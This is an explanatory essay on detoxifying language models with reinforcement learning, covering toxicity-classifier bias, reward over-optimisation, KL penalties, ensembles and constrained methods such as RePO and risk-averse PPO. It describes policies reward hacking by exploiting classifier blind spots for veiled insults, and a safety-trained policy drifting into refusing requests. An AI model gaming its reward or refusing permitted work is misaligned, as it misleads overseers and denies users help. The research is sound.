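Welbl and colleagues, at DeepMind, compared Perspective with human raters before and after detoxification. None of their methods used reinforcement learning. They started with a language model of 1.4 billion parameters, trained on web pages. The first method removed pages with high Perspective scores and trained a new model on the rest. The strictest cut-off, 0.05, left only 22% of the pages. The second method filtered the model's outputs. It generated up to four outputs and used the first that a separate classifier scored below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring one if none did. The third was PPLM, which Faal and colleagues also tested. Welbl and colleagues also combined the methods.

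Combining all three reduced the probability of toxicity, as measured by Perspective, from 0.87 to 0.08 on toxic prompts and from 0.44 to 0.01 on non-toxic ones.

The researchers prepared 300 outputs per setting for human evaluation, and at least three raters judged whether each output added to the toxicity of its prompt. High-scoring outputs had become rare, so the researchers deliberately included more of them and weighted the averages to compensate. Average human ratings and average Perspective scores fell together, so the methods did reduce the toxicity that people perceived.

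Human raters agreed with Perspective much less on outputs it scored above 0.75. The stronger the detoxification, the fewer of these outputs the raters considered toxic, and after the strongest measures most were false positives. The evidence for the strongest measures is thin, since only three outputs scored that high when all three methods were combined, but the same trend appeared across the other settings.

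Part of the trend arises because detoxification leaves fewer toxic texts for the classifier to flag, while the harmless texts that trigger it remain. At Detoxify's error rates from the table, about 70% of the texts it flags are toxic if 7.6% of all texts are toxic. If detoxification reduces the share of toxic texts to 1% and the error rates stay the same, only about 23% of flagged texts are toxic.

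Identity terms became much more common among the flagged outputs. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the original model's outputs with a score above 0.5, and in 30.2% of those from the model trained on the most strictly filtered pages. The second model had far fewer outputs above 0.5, so the higher percentage doesn't mean that it mentioned gay people more often. Some of the mentions were toxic. One of the researchers checked 50 outputs and judged 34% toxic and 32% false positives, with the rest unclear.

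Perspective also showed a difference between dialects that human raters did not. The strictly filtered model's probability of toxicity was 0.22 when prompted with tweets in African American English and 0.14 with tweets in White Aligned English. Average human ratings were 0.02 and 0.04, a difference well within the margin of error for 100 outputs per setting.

### What the errors do as a reward

Suppose a policy can finish the sentence "My new neighbour is" in three ways, and the reward is one minus the toxicity score. The scores here are invented.

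| Continuation | Toxicity score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| "a piano teacher" | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| "a gay piano teacher" | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| "one of those people who lower the tone" | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The second continuation is a false positive, and its low reward trains the policy not to mention that somebody is gay. The third is toxic, but the classifier misses it, so it is barely penalized and receives twice the reward of a harmless sentence. Training can magnify both errors, because the policy moves towards whatever the classifier scores well.

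Indirect evidence suggests that classifier errors pass into models in this way. Welbl and colleagues studied a model that predicted text about actresses and actors equally well. After they filtered its training data with Perspective, it became worse at both, but more so for actresses. Its predictions also worsened more for African American English than for White Aligned English. Filtering data differs from reinforcement learning, but it relied on the same scores.

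*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found a similar bias in reward models trained on human preferences. The models' scores agreed with human preferences 4% less often on texts in African American Language than on matching texts in White Mainstream English, and were often lower for the African American Language texts. The models favoured replies in White Mainstream English even when the prompt was in African American Language. Training a policy on those rewards would encourage it to abandon the user's dialect, even if the user had written nothing offensive.

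### When raters disagree

Some of what counts as classifier error is disagreement between human raters about what is toxic. Researchers often measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) reports 0.56 for toxicity after three rounds of rater training, and between 0.46 and 0.64 for earlier datasets. Welbl and colleagues got 0.48. Their raters were unsure how to treat sarcasm, neutral reports of crime or war, quotations of toxic text, and rudeness towards groups such as Nazis.

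Raters' judgments of toxicity vary with their identities and beliefs, so a majority vote depends on who the raters are. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Mason and colleagues (2021) surveyed 17,280 people about comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan. With other factors held constant, the odds of calling a comment toxic were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ participants as for others. Where Perspective was 90% sure that content was toxic, only half of the participants agreed. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* describes a 2022 study in which raters with more racist beliefs were less likely to call anti-Black language toxic and more likely to call African American English toxic.

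*ToxiFrench* (2025) argues that disagreement between annotators limits accuracy. Its two annotators agreed on about 90% of French comments, and the paper treats this as the highest accuracy any classifier could achieve on the dataset. The limit is less strict than it sounds, because individual quirks partly cancel out in a vote, and a classifier can therefore learn to predict the majority's view better than any one person does. But it can't satisfy everyone. If three out of five raters find a joke toxic, some raters will disagree with either label, and a policy trained on the label will learn one side's view as though it were a fact.

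### Attempts at better classifiers

One approach is to improve the training data. After the problem with identity terms emerged, Jigsaw released about 250,000 comments labeled with the identities they mention and later added individual ratings from almost 9,000 people, according to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw's AI-powered toxic language detector is now processing 500 million requests daily*. Faal and colleagues used identity labels of this kind for their reward classifier. In the 2025 audit, Perspective flagged only 1.2% of harmless ToxiGen sentences, the lowest rate of the five services, which suggests that the problem can be reduced. The trade-off is that Perspective also missed more of the toxic sentences than any other service.

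Developers can also generate extra examples. *ToxiGAN* (2026) used a language model to guide the generation of synthetic toxic text. On average across four datasets, adding this text to the training data improved classifiers more than rival methods did. The repetitive insults that Pletenev and colleagues found show why such methods need to produce varied text.

Making better use of the raters' votes has proved harder. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) trained classifiers to separate hateful, offensive and normal posts. Classifiers trained on majority labels were more than 22 percentage points less accurate on posts where raters had disagreed. Training on the proportion of votes didn't close the gap, and predicting each rater separately widened it to 28 points. Kumar and colleagues had more success by tuning a classifier to each person, which improved accuracy by 86% on average.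 This suits a filter that each reader can adjust, but it is harder to apply to a policy that serves many people, because the developer still has to decide whose classifier supplies the reward.

Reward models trained directly on human preferences have similar problems. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examined one before and after it trained on 160,800 pairs of answers, in which a person had chosen the more helpful or harmless answer. The model's agreement with those choices rose from 57% to 74%. But it now got 8% of the pairs wrong that it had previously got right, and rewriting answers in a more positive tone often made its errors worse. Some of the remaining disagreement may come from mistaken labels. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human choice on only 34% of the pairs that the reward model got wrong both times.

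Overall agreement with human labels is also an unreliable way to choose between classifiers. Yue and Vance compared language models with human raters, having each model flag as many comments as the raters did. Haiku, rating comments from 0 to 100, agreed with the raters better than Google's Gemma did. But toxicity rose as a conversation went on according to Haiku's ratings, while it fell according to Gemma's and the human raters'. Haiku's mistakes were concentrated in replies that addressed somebody as "you". A developer choosing a reward classifier would need to know which kinds of text it gets wrong, as well as how often.

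## How optimisation exploits the classifier's errors

Each mistake affects one text when a classifier is used as a filter, but when its score is the reward, training makes the outputs it wrongly scores well more common, so a rare mistake can come to affect most of the policy's outputs. The size of this effect depends on how much more reward the misclassified toxic text receives than harmless text, and on beta, the weight of the KL penalty.

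### The policy that maximises the objective

The objective J(π) has an exact solution. For a single prompt, J(π) is a sum over every possible output y:

J(π) = Σ π(y) · [ r(y) − β · log( π(y) / π₀(y) ) ]

Taking β outside the sum and moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

J(π) = β · Σ π(y) · log( π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / π(y) )

The terms π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) do not generally add up to one, so they are not yet probabilities. Dividing each by their sum, Z, turns them into a policy:

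π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

With this definition, the objective becomes

J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence in the second term is never negative, and it is zero only when π and π* are identical, so π* is the policy that maximises J. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives this proof line by line. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the result as a belief update, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

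The best policy multiplies each output's reference probability by exp(reward/beta) and rescales the results to sum to one. Only differences in reward matter, because adding the same amount to every reward cancels out in the rescaling. If one output has a reward 1 higher than another, the ratio of their probabilities grows by a factor of exp(1/beta), which is 2.7 at a beta of 1 and 55 at a beta of 0.25.

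### A worked example

Suppose 90% of the reference model's output is neutral, 8% is overtly toxic, and 2% is toxic but missed by the classifier. The reward is 2 for neutral text, −3 for overtly toxic text, and 3 for missed toxic text. These figures are invented, but the formula gives exact results for them.

| Beta | Overt toxicity | Missed toxicity | All toxicity | Average reward | KL from reference (nats) |
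|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8% | 2% | 10% | 1.62 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.7% | 3.5% | 4.2% | 2.00 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.06% | 5.7% | 5.7% | 2.05 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | under 0.001% | 14% | 14% | 2.14 | 0.24 |
| 0.25 | under 0.001% | 55% | 55% | 2.55 | 1.50 |

The average reward rises with every reduction in beta, and overt toxicity nearly disappears. True toxicity falls at first, because the policy loses more overt toxicity than it gains of the kind the classifier misses. It is lowest, at 4.2%, when beta is about 2. Below that, true toxicity rises because almost no overt toxicity is left to remove and the missed kind keeps growing.

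This can happen while the policy is still close to the reference model. In the last row, more than half of the policy's text is toxic at a divergence of 1.5 nats. Even a policy that wrote only toxic text that the classifier misses would have a divergence of just 3.9 nats (the natural logarithm of 50). The target of 18 nats in the run by Faal and colleagues would easily have allowed that.

The result depends on the classifier scoring missed toxicity as less toxic than neutral text. If both received a reward of 2, missed toxicity would rise only from 2% to 2.2%, because it and neutral text would grow by the same proportion to replace overt toxicity. A classifier that gives veiled insults the same score as harmless remarks therefore does little damage in this way. The danger comes from insults that score as less toxic than ordinary text. Such insults exist, since Perspective scored the toxic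 sentence as no more toxic than the harmless one in about a sixth of the ToxiGen pairs.

Real training does not reach π*, partly because the policy learns only from outputs it samples. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) trained policies to solve problems, with a language model's verdict as the only reward and no KL penalty. In one run, only five of the policy's 76,800 samples were of the kind that could exploit the judge, and the exploit never became common. By the same logic, the veiled insults most likely to spread in a detoxification run are those the reference model already writes fairly often.

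### Over-optimisation curves

In the table, the reward keeps rising while true quality improves and then worsens. This pattern is called over-optimisation. Lambert's *Over Optimization*, a chapter of an online textbook, distinguishes it from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. An over-optimised policy may earn a high reward on new prompts too, but the reward no longer tracks what its designers wanted.

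The classic measurements come from OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Using human ratings to track true quality throughout training would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with six billion parameters instead and called its score the "gold" reward. This model compared 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing.

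They then optimised against each proxy in two ways. One was PPO, without a KL penalty in most runs. The other was best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from an unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. In both cases the gold reward rose and later fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, these curves fitted the gold reward:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d · (a − b · d)

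Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (a − b · log d)

R is the gain in gold reward over the initial policy. The constant a describes the early improvement, and b describes how quickly it wears off. (The paper calls them alpha and beta, but its beta is unrelated to the KL penalty.) The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). If a were 1 and b were 0.4, the gain would peak at a divergence of about 20 nats and fall to zero at about 148 nats.

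Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so their gold reward began to fall later in optimisation. More training data generally helped too, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Policy size mattered less. A policy with six billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold reward peaked at nearly the same divergence.

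Random noise in a reward cannot easily explain the decline. If the noise is independent of true quality and both follow a normal distribution, some high-reward outputs are chosen only because noise raised their scores, but selecting for reward still raises true quality. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to outputs that become unlike the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length well after it stops helping. The worked example shows that a decline can also happen on text similar to the training data, if the classifier's errors raise the rewards of toxic outputs.

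Gao and colleagues trained their proxies on answers written by the policy itself. Most toxicity classifiers learn from comments written by people, so their scores may be unreliable for some of the policy's outputs from the start of a detoxification run.

### What later work confirms and revises

Later experiments have found the same rise and fall in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods related to DPO, which have no separate reward model to exploit. It measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers. The 2022 curve for reinforcement learning also fitted these results, with half the error of a quadratic curve. A 2026 survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, concludes that the pattern is consistent across training methods and model sizes.

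*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a more recent example with stronger graders. Its policies were trained on medical and scientific questions, with a language model checking each answer against a list of criteria. The weaker grader, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a reference panel 76% to 82% of the time, and the stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, 92%. With the weaker grader, the medical policy's score on HealthBench, a separate benchmark, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the stronger grader, the score was still rising when training ended, but the panel still rejected a notable share of the criteria that this grader newly counted as met.

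The main revision concerns data. Gao and colleagues found no clear formula for how the curves depend on the amount of it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved an upper limit for a simplified model:

gain in true reward ≤ σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

K is the permitted KL divergence from the reference model, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, σ is the spread of true quality among outputs, and p is the share of all outputs that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, increasing it further cannot raise the limit. Ten times as much data raises this threshold by only about 2.3 nats.

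The researchers checked the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The square root of log M explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the best achievable gain. Plain log M did almost as well, and slightly better in two of the ten tests. They selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model rather than training a policy, so the formula still needs testing on PPO.

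Faal and colleagues trained their toxicity classifier on about 1.8 million comments. The natural logarithm of 1.8 million is 14.4, and their 18-nat target is above that. This rough check suggests that a large dataset doesn't justify a very loose KL penalty. It doesn't show that their run went too far, because a labelled comment is not a comparison, and much of the divergence under PPO comes from changes that have little to do with the reward.

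### When a KL penalty fails to protect

Developers use the KL penalty to keep the policy close to text on which the reward is trustworthy. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that this can fail completely if the reward's errors are heavy-tailed. They treat the reward as the sum of true quality and an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds x falls more slowly than any exponential curve, so that exp(tx) · P(error > x) grows without limit as x increases, for every positive t.

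Suppose one output in 100 million earns an absurd reward of 10,000. A new policy produces such outputs one time in 1,000 and otherwise copies the reference model. Its average reward is higher by 10, but its divergence from the reference model is only about 0.01 nats, because 99.9% of its behaviour is unchanged. When the error is heavy-tailed, there are always more extreme outputs, so some policy can reach any average reward with arbitrarily small divergence. If those outputs are no better than ordinary text, true quality has not improved.

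With a light-tailed error, such an output is far rarer. If its reference probability were exp(−10,000), raising it to one in 1,000 would take about 10 nats of KL divergence instead of 0.01, and the penalty would have some effect. Kwa and colleagues also proved that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty lets the best policy's true quality grow without limit.

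If a detoxification run failed catastrophically in this way, the average reward would rise sharply while most toxic outputs stayed the same. Kwa and colleagues think true quality would probably stay near its starting level if the algorithm also adjusted beta to hold the divergence at a target, as Faal and colleagues' algorithm did.

The reward models they tested do not seem to have this problem. They scored 16,000 texts by Llama 7B-chat with the reward model Starling 7B-alpha, and the distribution of rewards looked roughly normal, and so light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. A policy that wrote the best of these 1% of the time would be about 13 nats from the original model and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it cannot rule out sequences with more extreme rewards.

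But light tails alone do not make a reward safe, because the reassuring theorem also requires errors to be independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect that Gao and colleagues saw gold rewards fall because errors depended on quality. They give an example in which errors average zero at every level of quality, but only mediocre outputs have any error. The highest rewards then go mostly to mediocre outputs whose errors happen to be positive. Toxicity classifiers do not meet the independence condition, since their errors cluster in particular kinds of text, such as implied insults. True toxicity reaches 55% in the worked example even though it has no extreme rewards.

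### Raw logits and bounded probabilities

A reward with a fixed upper limit cannot be heavy-tailed, so Kwa and colleagues suggest bounded rewards as one solution. Wu and colleagues used a bounded reward, 1 minus a Perspective score, which always lies between 0 and 1, whereas a raw logit has no upper limit.

Bounding the reward also shrinks the differences between high rewards. The logistic function, 1/(1 + exp(−r)), converts the example's rewards of 2, −3 and 3 into 0.88, 0.05 and 0.95. Toxic text that the classifier misses then gets a reward only 0.07 higher than neutral text. At a beta of 0.25, true toxicity would be 3.2% instead of 55%.

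That comparison overstates the bounded reward's advantage, because shrinking every reward has much the same effect as raising beta. If the developer also lowered beta to 0.02, true toxicity would rise to 45%. A fairer comparison uses the best beta for each reward. True toxicity can then fall to 3.2% with the bounded reward and 4.2% with the logit, so the bounded reward still has a modest advantage in this example.

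A bounded reward gives little guidance to a policy that writes mostly very toxic text, and it can also hide outcomes that matter, as Kwa and colleagues point out. In their example, a trading program's reward would no longer reflect huge gains or losses. The equivalent for toxicity would be a reward that treats a mild insult and a death threat as almost equally bad. Exploitation also remains possible. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a beta of 0.1, training can still multiply the ratio of two outputs' probabilities by up to exp(10), or about 22,000.

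### How much of this happens in detoxification

There is little evidence specific to toxicity. The formula shows that the effect is possible, and the gold-reward experiments show it occurring with other rewards, but detoxification studies have mostly found that different measures improve together.

In the study by Faal and colleagues, training against a different reward classifier also improved toxicity scores from Perspective. Hu and colleagues used PPO to detoxify the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo and scored the results with the reward classifier and three others. The training methods compared similarly on all four. *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* (2024) found similar agreement between Perspective and an open classifier, although its method steered the model's word choices as it generated text instead of training it by reinforcement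 learning. Such checks could still miss errors that all the classifiers share.

Human ratings are rarer, but those collected by Welbl and colleagues and in the Quark experiment also showed that toxicity fell. The closest thing to a warning from reinforcement learning is that Quark beat PPO on Perspective's scores, but the human raters did not confirm its lead. Readers may not have found the text any less toxic after some of the last improvement in the score, though the raters recorded so many ties that they could easily have missed a small difference.

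Zhao and colleagues provide a small example of a reward that stops being informative. They trained DistilGPT2, a compact version of GPT-2, to finish "This man is a" with at most two tokens, using a toxicity classifier's non-toxic logit as the reward. The outputs were short enough to calculate the exact probability of producing any word on a list made up mostly of swear words. PPO reduced this probability quickly at first and then hardly at all. The researchers' own method reduced it much further, but the average rewards were nearly identical, so they did not show which policy swore less. Toxicity did not rise in this experiment.

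Exploitation can also produce text that isn't toxic. In *Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling*, Zhou, Ji and colleagues trained Llama 2 with PPO on a reward for safe answers, and the policy drifted into refusing requests. Its helpfulness score dropped from −2.65 to −12.23, while GPT-4 preferred its answers on safety only 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. A refusal easily earns a safety reward because it contains little that a classifier would flag as unsafe. This may help explain why detoxification runs seldom end in veiled abuse. If bland text or refusals score at least as well as insults that the classifier misses, and are more common in the reference model's output, training will favour them.

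None of these experiments showed a policy becoming more toxic to human readers while its score from the reward classifier improved. But few used human raters to check for this, and most used small models and short outputs.

### Early stopping and stronger penalties

The simplest defence is to stop training before true quality declines. In the medical run with the weaker grader, stopping at step 200 would have kept the quarter of the HealthBench gain that the policy later lost. Knowing when to stop is difficult because the reward keeps rising. Lambert describes a 2022 experiment by Bai and colleagues, who split their preference data in half and trained a reward model on each half. They used one model to supply the reward and the other as a check. After about 150,000 training samples, gains in the first model's score no longer carried over to the second's.

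Gao and colleagues found that a stronger KL penalty amounted to stopping training earlier, because the gold reward depended on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, whatever the penalty. At the same divergence, a policy trained with a penalty earned a higher proxy reward but no more gold reward. Lambert writes that a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given divergence, but Gao and colleagues' measurements do not support that. They warn, however, that their result may depend heavily on the training settings.

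Neither defence corrects the classifier. In the worked example, the best beta reduces true toxicity from 10% to 4.2%, but missed toxicity still rises from 2% to 3.5%. A stronger penalty would limit that rise but leave more overt toxicity.

### Several reward models together

Another defence is to train several reward models and use the average or lowest of their scores as the reward. Suppose a second classifier in the worked example scored missed toxicity at −1 and everything else the same as the first. The average reward for missed toxicity would be 1, below the 2 for neutral text. At a beta of 0.25, the share of missed toxicity would fall to 0.04% instead of rising to 55%.

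If the second classifier also gave missed toxicity a 3, combining the scores would change nothing. Classifiers trained on the same comments are likely to miss the same toxic text. Taking the lowest score protects best against missed toxicity, but it also means that a false positive from any one classifier penalises harmless text, including text that merely mentions minority groups.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested this defence in a gold-reward experiment like Gao and colleagues'. The ensembles helped, but *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) describes the improvement as limited.

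### Retraining the classifier on the policy's outputs

Developers can also pause training, ask people to label the policy's latest outputs, and retrain the reward model on them. This brings the text that the policy now writes into the reward model's training data. Gao and colleagues used their curve to estimate the benefit. If the policy travels a total distance d in k equal stages, with a fresh reward model for each, the final gold reward increases by

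b · d · log k

Going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four, so each extra round adds less than the last. The estimate assumes that a and b stay the same in every round.

Wolf and colleagues tested the idea over four rounds, using a 410-million-parameter policy and a seven-billion-parameter gold model in place of human raters. Over-optimisation shrank with each round, but most versions of the method improved little after the third, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Training each new reward model on the labels from all rounds so far worked far better than using only the latest labels or combining old and new reward models. Restarting from the original policy each round was also safest, because policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early over-optimisation.

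For detoxification, the new labels have to come from people or from a clearly better classifier, because the old one would repeat its mistakes. Raters would also need to see many high-reward outputs, since missed toxicity collects there. The retrained classifier wouldn't have to recognise every veiled insult. In the worked example, lowering the reward for missed toxicity from 3 to 2 is enough to hold its share at 2.2%.

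Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) automate part of the search in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*. They train one policy to find flaws in a fixed reward model, and a second model, the auditor, to detect outputs that exploit those flaws by examining the reward model's internal activity. During the main training run, the auditor reduces the reward for outputs that look like exploits. An auditor trained on one kind of task also helped suppress exploits in others. But the auditor can learn only from exploits that somebody has identified, and for veiled insults that again requires a judge who can recognise what the classifier missed.

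## Why a better average can hide worse prompts

Training can make the outputs for some prompts more toxic even if the classifier never makes a mistake. The objective J(π) averages over prompts and outputs, so if the toxicity score falls by 0.05 on 90 out of 100 prompts and rises by 0.20 on the other ten, the mean still falls by 0.025.

Averaging alone does not explain why a prompt would get worse. On any single prompt, the reference model earns its average reward and has no KL penalty. The best policy for that prompt, π*, must do at least as well after subtracting its own penalty:

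(average reward under π*) − β · KL(π* ‖ π₀) ≥ (average reward under π₀)

The KL term is never negative, so the average reward under π* is at least as high as under π₀. If a policy could choose its outputs for each prompt independently, the best policy would be no more toxic than the reference model on any prompt.

A language model can't do this, because the same weights produce its outputs for every prompt. Training might make the model's writing more formal, which could remove the swearing from most outputs but turn a confused rant about immigrants into a polished argument for expelling them. An accurate classifier would give the polished argument a low reward, but the change would still improve the objective if outputs for enough other prompts improved. The effect of each type of prompt on the objective depends on its share of the training set. If a type makes up 1% of the set, its average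 toxicity score can rise by 0.50 while raising the overall mean by only 0.005. A type that is absent from the training set doesn't affect the objective.

### Staying toxic and becoming more toxic

A lower average toxicity score across all prompts can hide prompts whose outputs stay toxic, such as one whose average falls only from 0.60 to 0.55 after training. It can also hide prompts whose outputs become more toxic than they were under the reference model, such as one whose average rises from 0.20 to 0.40. Only a rise like this means that training did harm.

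Studies of this problem have mostly counted the unsafe outputs that remain after training, which is evidence of prompts staying toxic.

### Safety compensation

Developers who train chat models often use two scores, a reward R for helpfulness and a cost C for harm. A response is safe if its cost is zero or less. Safe RLHF, a method from 2023, maximises the average reward while keeping the average cost within a limit, usually zero:

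E[ C(x, y) ] ≤ 0

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two prompts. The response to the first has a cost of −10 and the response to the second has a cost of 5. The average, −2.5, meets the limit even though the second response is unsafe. The paper calls this "safety compensation".

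Safe RLHF enforces its limit by maximising R − λC and adjusting the weight λ during training. The weight rises when the average cost is above zero and falls when it is below. In the example, the pressure to fix the unsafe response would therefore weaken.

Using the same weight for every prompt can even make harmful answers more common than they were before training. Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, show that the best policy for a given λ is

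π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp( (R(y) − λ · C(y)) / β ) / Z

The formula from the previous section applies here with R − λC as the reward. Suppose that, for one prompt, a harmful answer scores 3 higher than a safe answer on helpfulness and 5 higher on cost. If λ is 0.4, the harmful answer's total is 1 higher, and at a beta of 1, training multiplies its odds against the safe answer by 2.7. If λ were 1, its total would be 2 lower and it would become rarer. A λ of 0.4 may meet the dataset's average cost limit but still be too low for this prompt. The harmful answer's odds rise in this example even though both scores are correct and training has fully optimized the policy.

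Liu, Zheng and Sun also measured how much costs can vary under a limit on their average. They trained versions of Llama 2 with a form of DPO that includes the limit, and scored five responses to each of 2,000 prompts. Their preferred version, with a λ of 0.4, had an average cost of −0.58, just inside the limit, but a standard deviation of 16.70. If the costs followed a normal distribution, about 49% of the responses would be unsafe.

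The average cost before this training was 10.63, so responses had become safer overall, and the result is evidence that some responses stayed unsafe. Ordinary DPO, trained for helpfulness alone, did raise the average cost, to 12.45.

### Rectified policy optimisation

Peng and colleagues replace the cost with a rectified cost, max(C, 0), which treats every safe response as having a cost of zero. The costs in their example become 0 and 5, which average 2.5, so the policy no longer meets a limit of zero. The average rectified cost is zero only if every response is safe.

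Their algorithm, RePO (rectified policy optimisation), samples a batch of prompts, generates a response to each, and scores the responses for helpfulness and harm. It then divides the batch according to whether the cost is above zero. For safe responses, the update aims only to increase helpfulness. For unsafe responses, it aims to increase

(helpfulness term − λ · cost term) / (1 + λ)

Both terms have the same form as PPO's usual objective, including its limit on the size of each update. Dividing by 1 + λ keeps the two parts of the batch on a similar scale. RePO then increases λ in proportion to the batch's average rectified cost, up to a fixed maximum. The rectified cost is never negative, so λ never falls, and very safe responses cannot weaken the penalty for unsafe ones.

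The researchers compared RePO with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, a DPO-based method that also limits the average cost. They used the cost model from training to judge responses to held-out prompts from the same dataset. They used GPT-4o to judge responses to a smaller set of prompts, mostly about hate speech, physical danger and other harmful topics.

| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Safe, according to the cost model | Safe, according to GPT-4o |
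|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | None | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | SACPO | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

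With Safe RLHF, Llama's average cost was well below zero, but 23% of its responses were still unsafe according to the same cost model.

Peng and colleagues also trained Alpaca-7B on prompts for which it already met the average limit, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Near the end of training, about a third of the 128 responses in each batch were still unsafe under the average constraint, compared with only a few under RePO.

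These results are evidence that some responses stayed unsafe. The share of safe responses rose in every comparison, and the figures don't show whether any prompt had a safe response before training and an unsafe one afterwards. The rectified cost may explain only part of the difference between the methods. For Alpaca-7B, the researchers used a Safe RLHF model its developers had already released. For Llama, they trained both versions themselves, but used a learning rate 2.5 times as high for RePO.

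RePO stops safe responses from making up for unsafe ones, but it still averages costs, so an improvement in one unsafe response can outweigh a decline in another. Suppose training changes the costs of two unsafe responses from 5 and 1 to 1 and 4. The average rectified cost falls from 3 to 2.5, although the second response has become worse.

### Training on the worst outputs

Another approach is to train on the worst cases instead of all of them. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average reward over the worst fraction α of cases:

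CVaR_α(R) = E[ R | R ≤ q_α ]

Here q_α is the cut-off for the worst fraction. Suppose eight of ten outputs earn a reward of 3, one earns 1 and one earns −4. The mean is 2.1, but the CVaR at an α of 0.2 is the average of the worst two, which is −1.5. Raising the eight good rewards would increase the mean and leave the CVaR unchanged. At an α of 1, CVaR is the mean.

Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues used this idea to train GPT-2 in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2025). One task was to continue comments from Wikipedia talk pages, collected by Jigsaw, and another used RealToxicityPrompts. They first fine-tuned GPT-2 on non-toxic text from each dataset and used the result as the reference model.

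Training then used PPO with batches of 128 outputs. For the first 30 iterations, the policy learned from the whole batch. After that, the algorithm discarded more and more of the highest-reward outputs until, in the Jigsaw task, it kept only the worst 26 in each batch. The change was gradual because a policy that learns only from failures at the start may never learn what a good continuation of a difficult prompt looks like.

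For RealToxicityPrompts, they reported the following results from one run of each method. Rewards come from a toxicity classifier, and higher is better.

| Model | Average reward, all prompts | Average reward, riskiest prompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 3.58 | 1.62 | 174 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic text (reference model) | 3.15 | 1.21 | 123 |
| Ordinary PPO | 4.29 | 2.44 | 147 |
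| Risk-averse PPO | 4.58 | 2.83 | 155 |

The riskiest prompts were those that the classifier gave a low score, with a cut-off of 5. They were probably more than a small minority, since the original GPT-2's outputs averaged only 3.58. In the Jigsaw task, the average reward on the riskiest prompts was 0.53 for the reference model, 1.69 after ordinary PPO and 2.06 after risk-averse PPO.

In the study, ordinary PPO doubled the average reward on the riskiest prompts compared with the reference model, and risk-averse training raised it further. Ordinary PPO therefore improved results on these prompts as a group but left the outputs more toxic than necessary. The only step that increased toxicity was the earlier fine-tuning on RealToxicityPrompts, which lowered the reward overall and on the riskiest prompts, even though the training text was non-toxic.

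Risk-averse training also improved the overall average, which is surprising for a method that ignores most good outputs. It may have done so by moving the policy further from the reference model than ordinary PPO did. An ordinary PPO run with a weaker KL penalty would be a fairer comparison.

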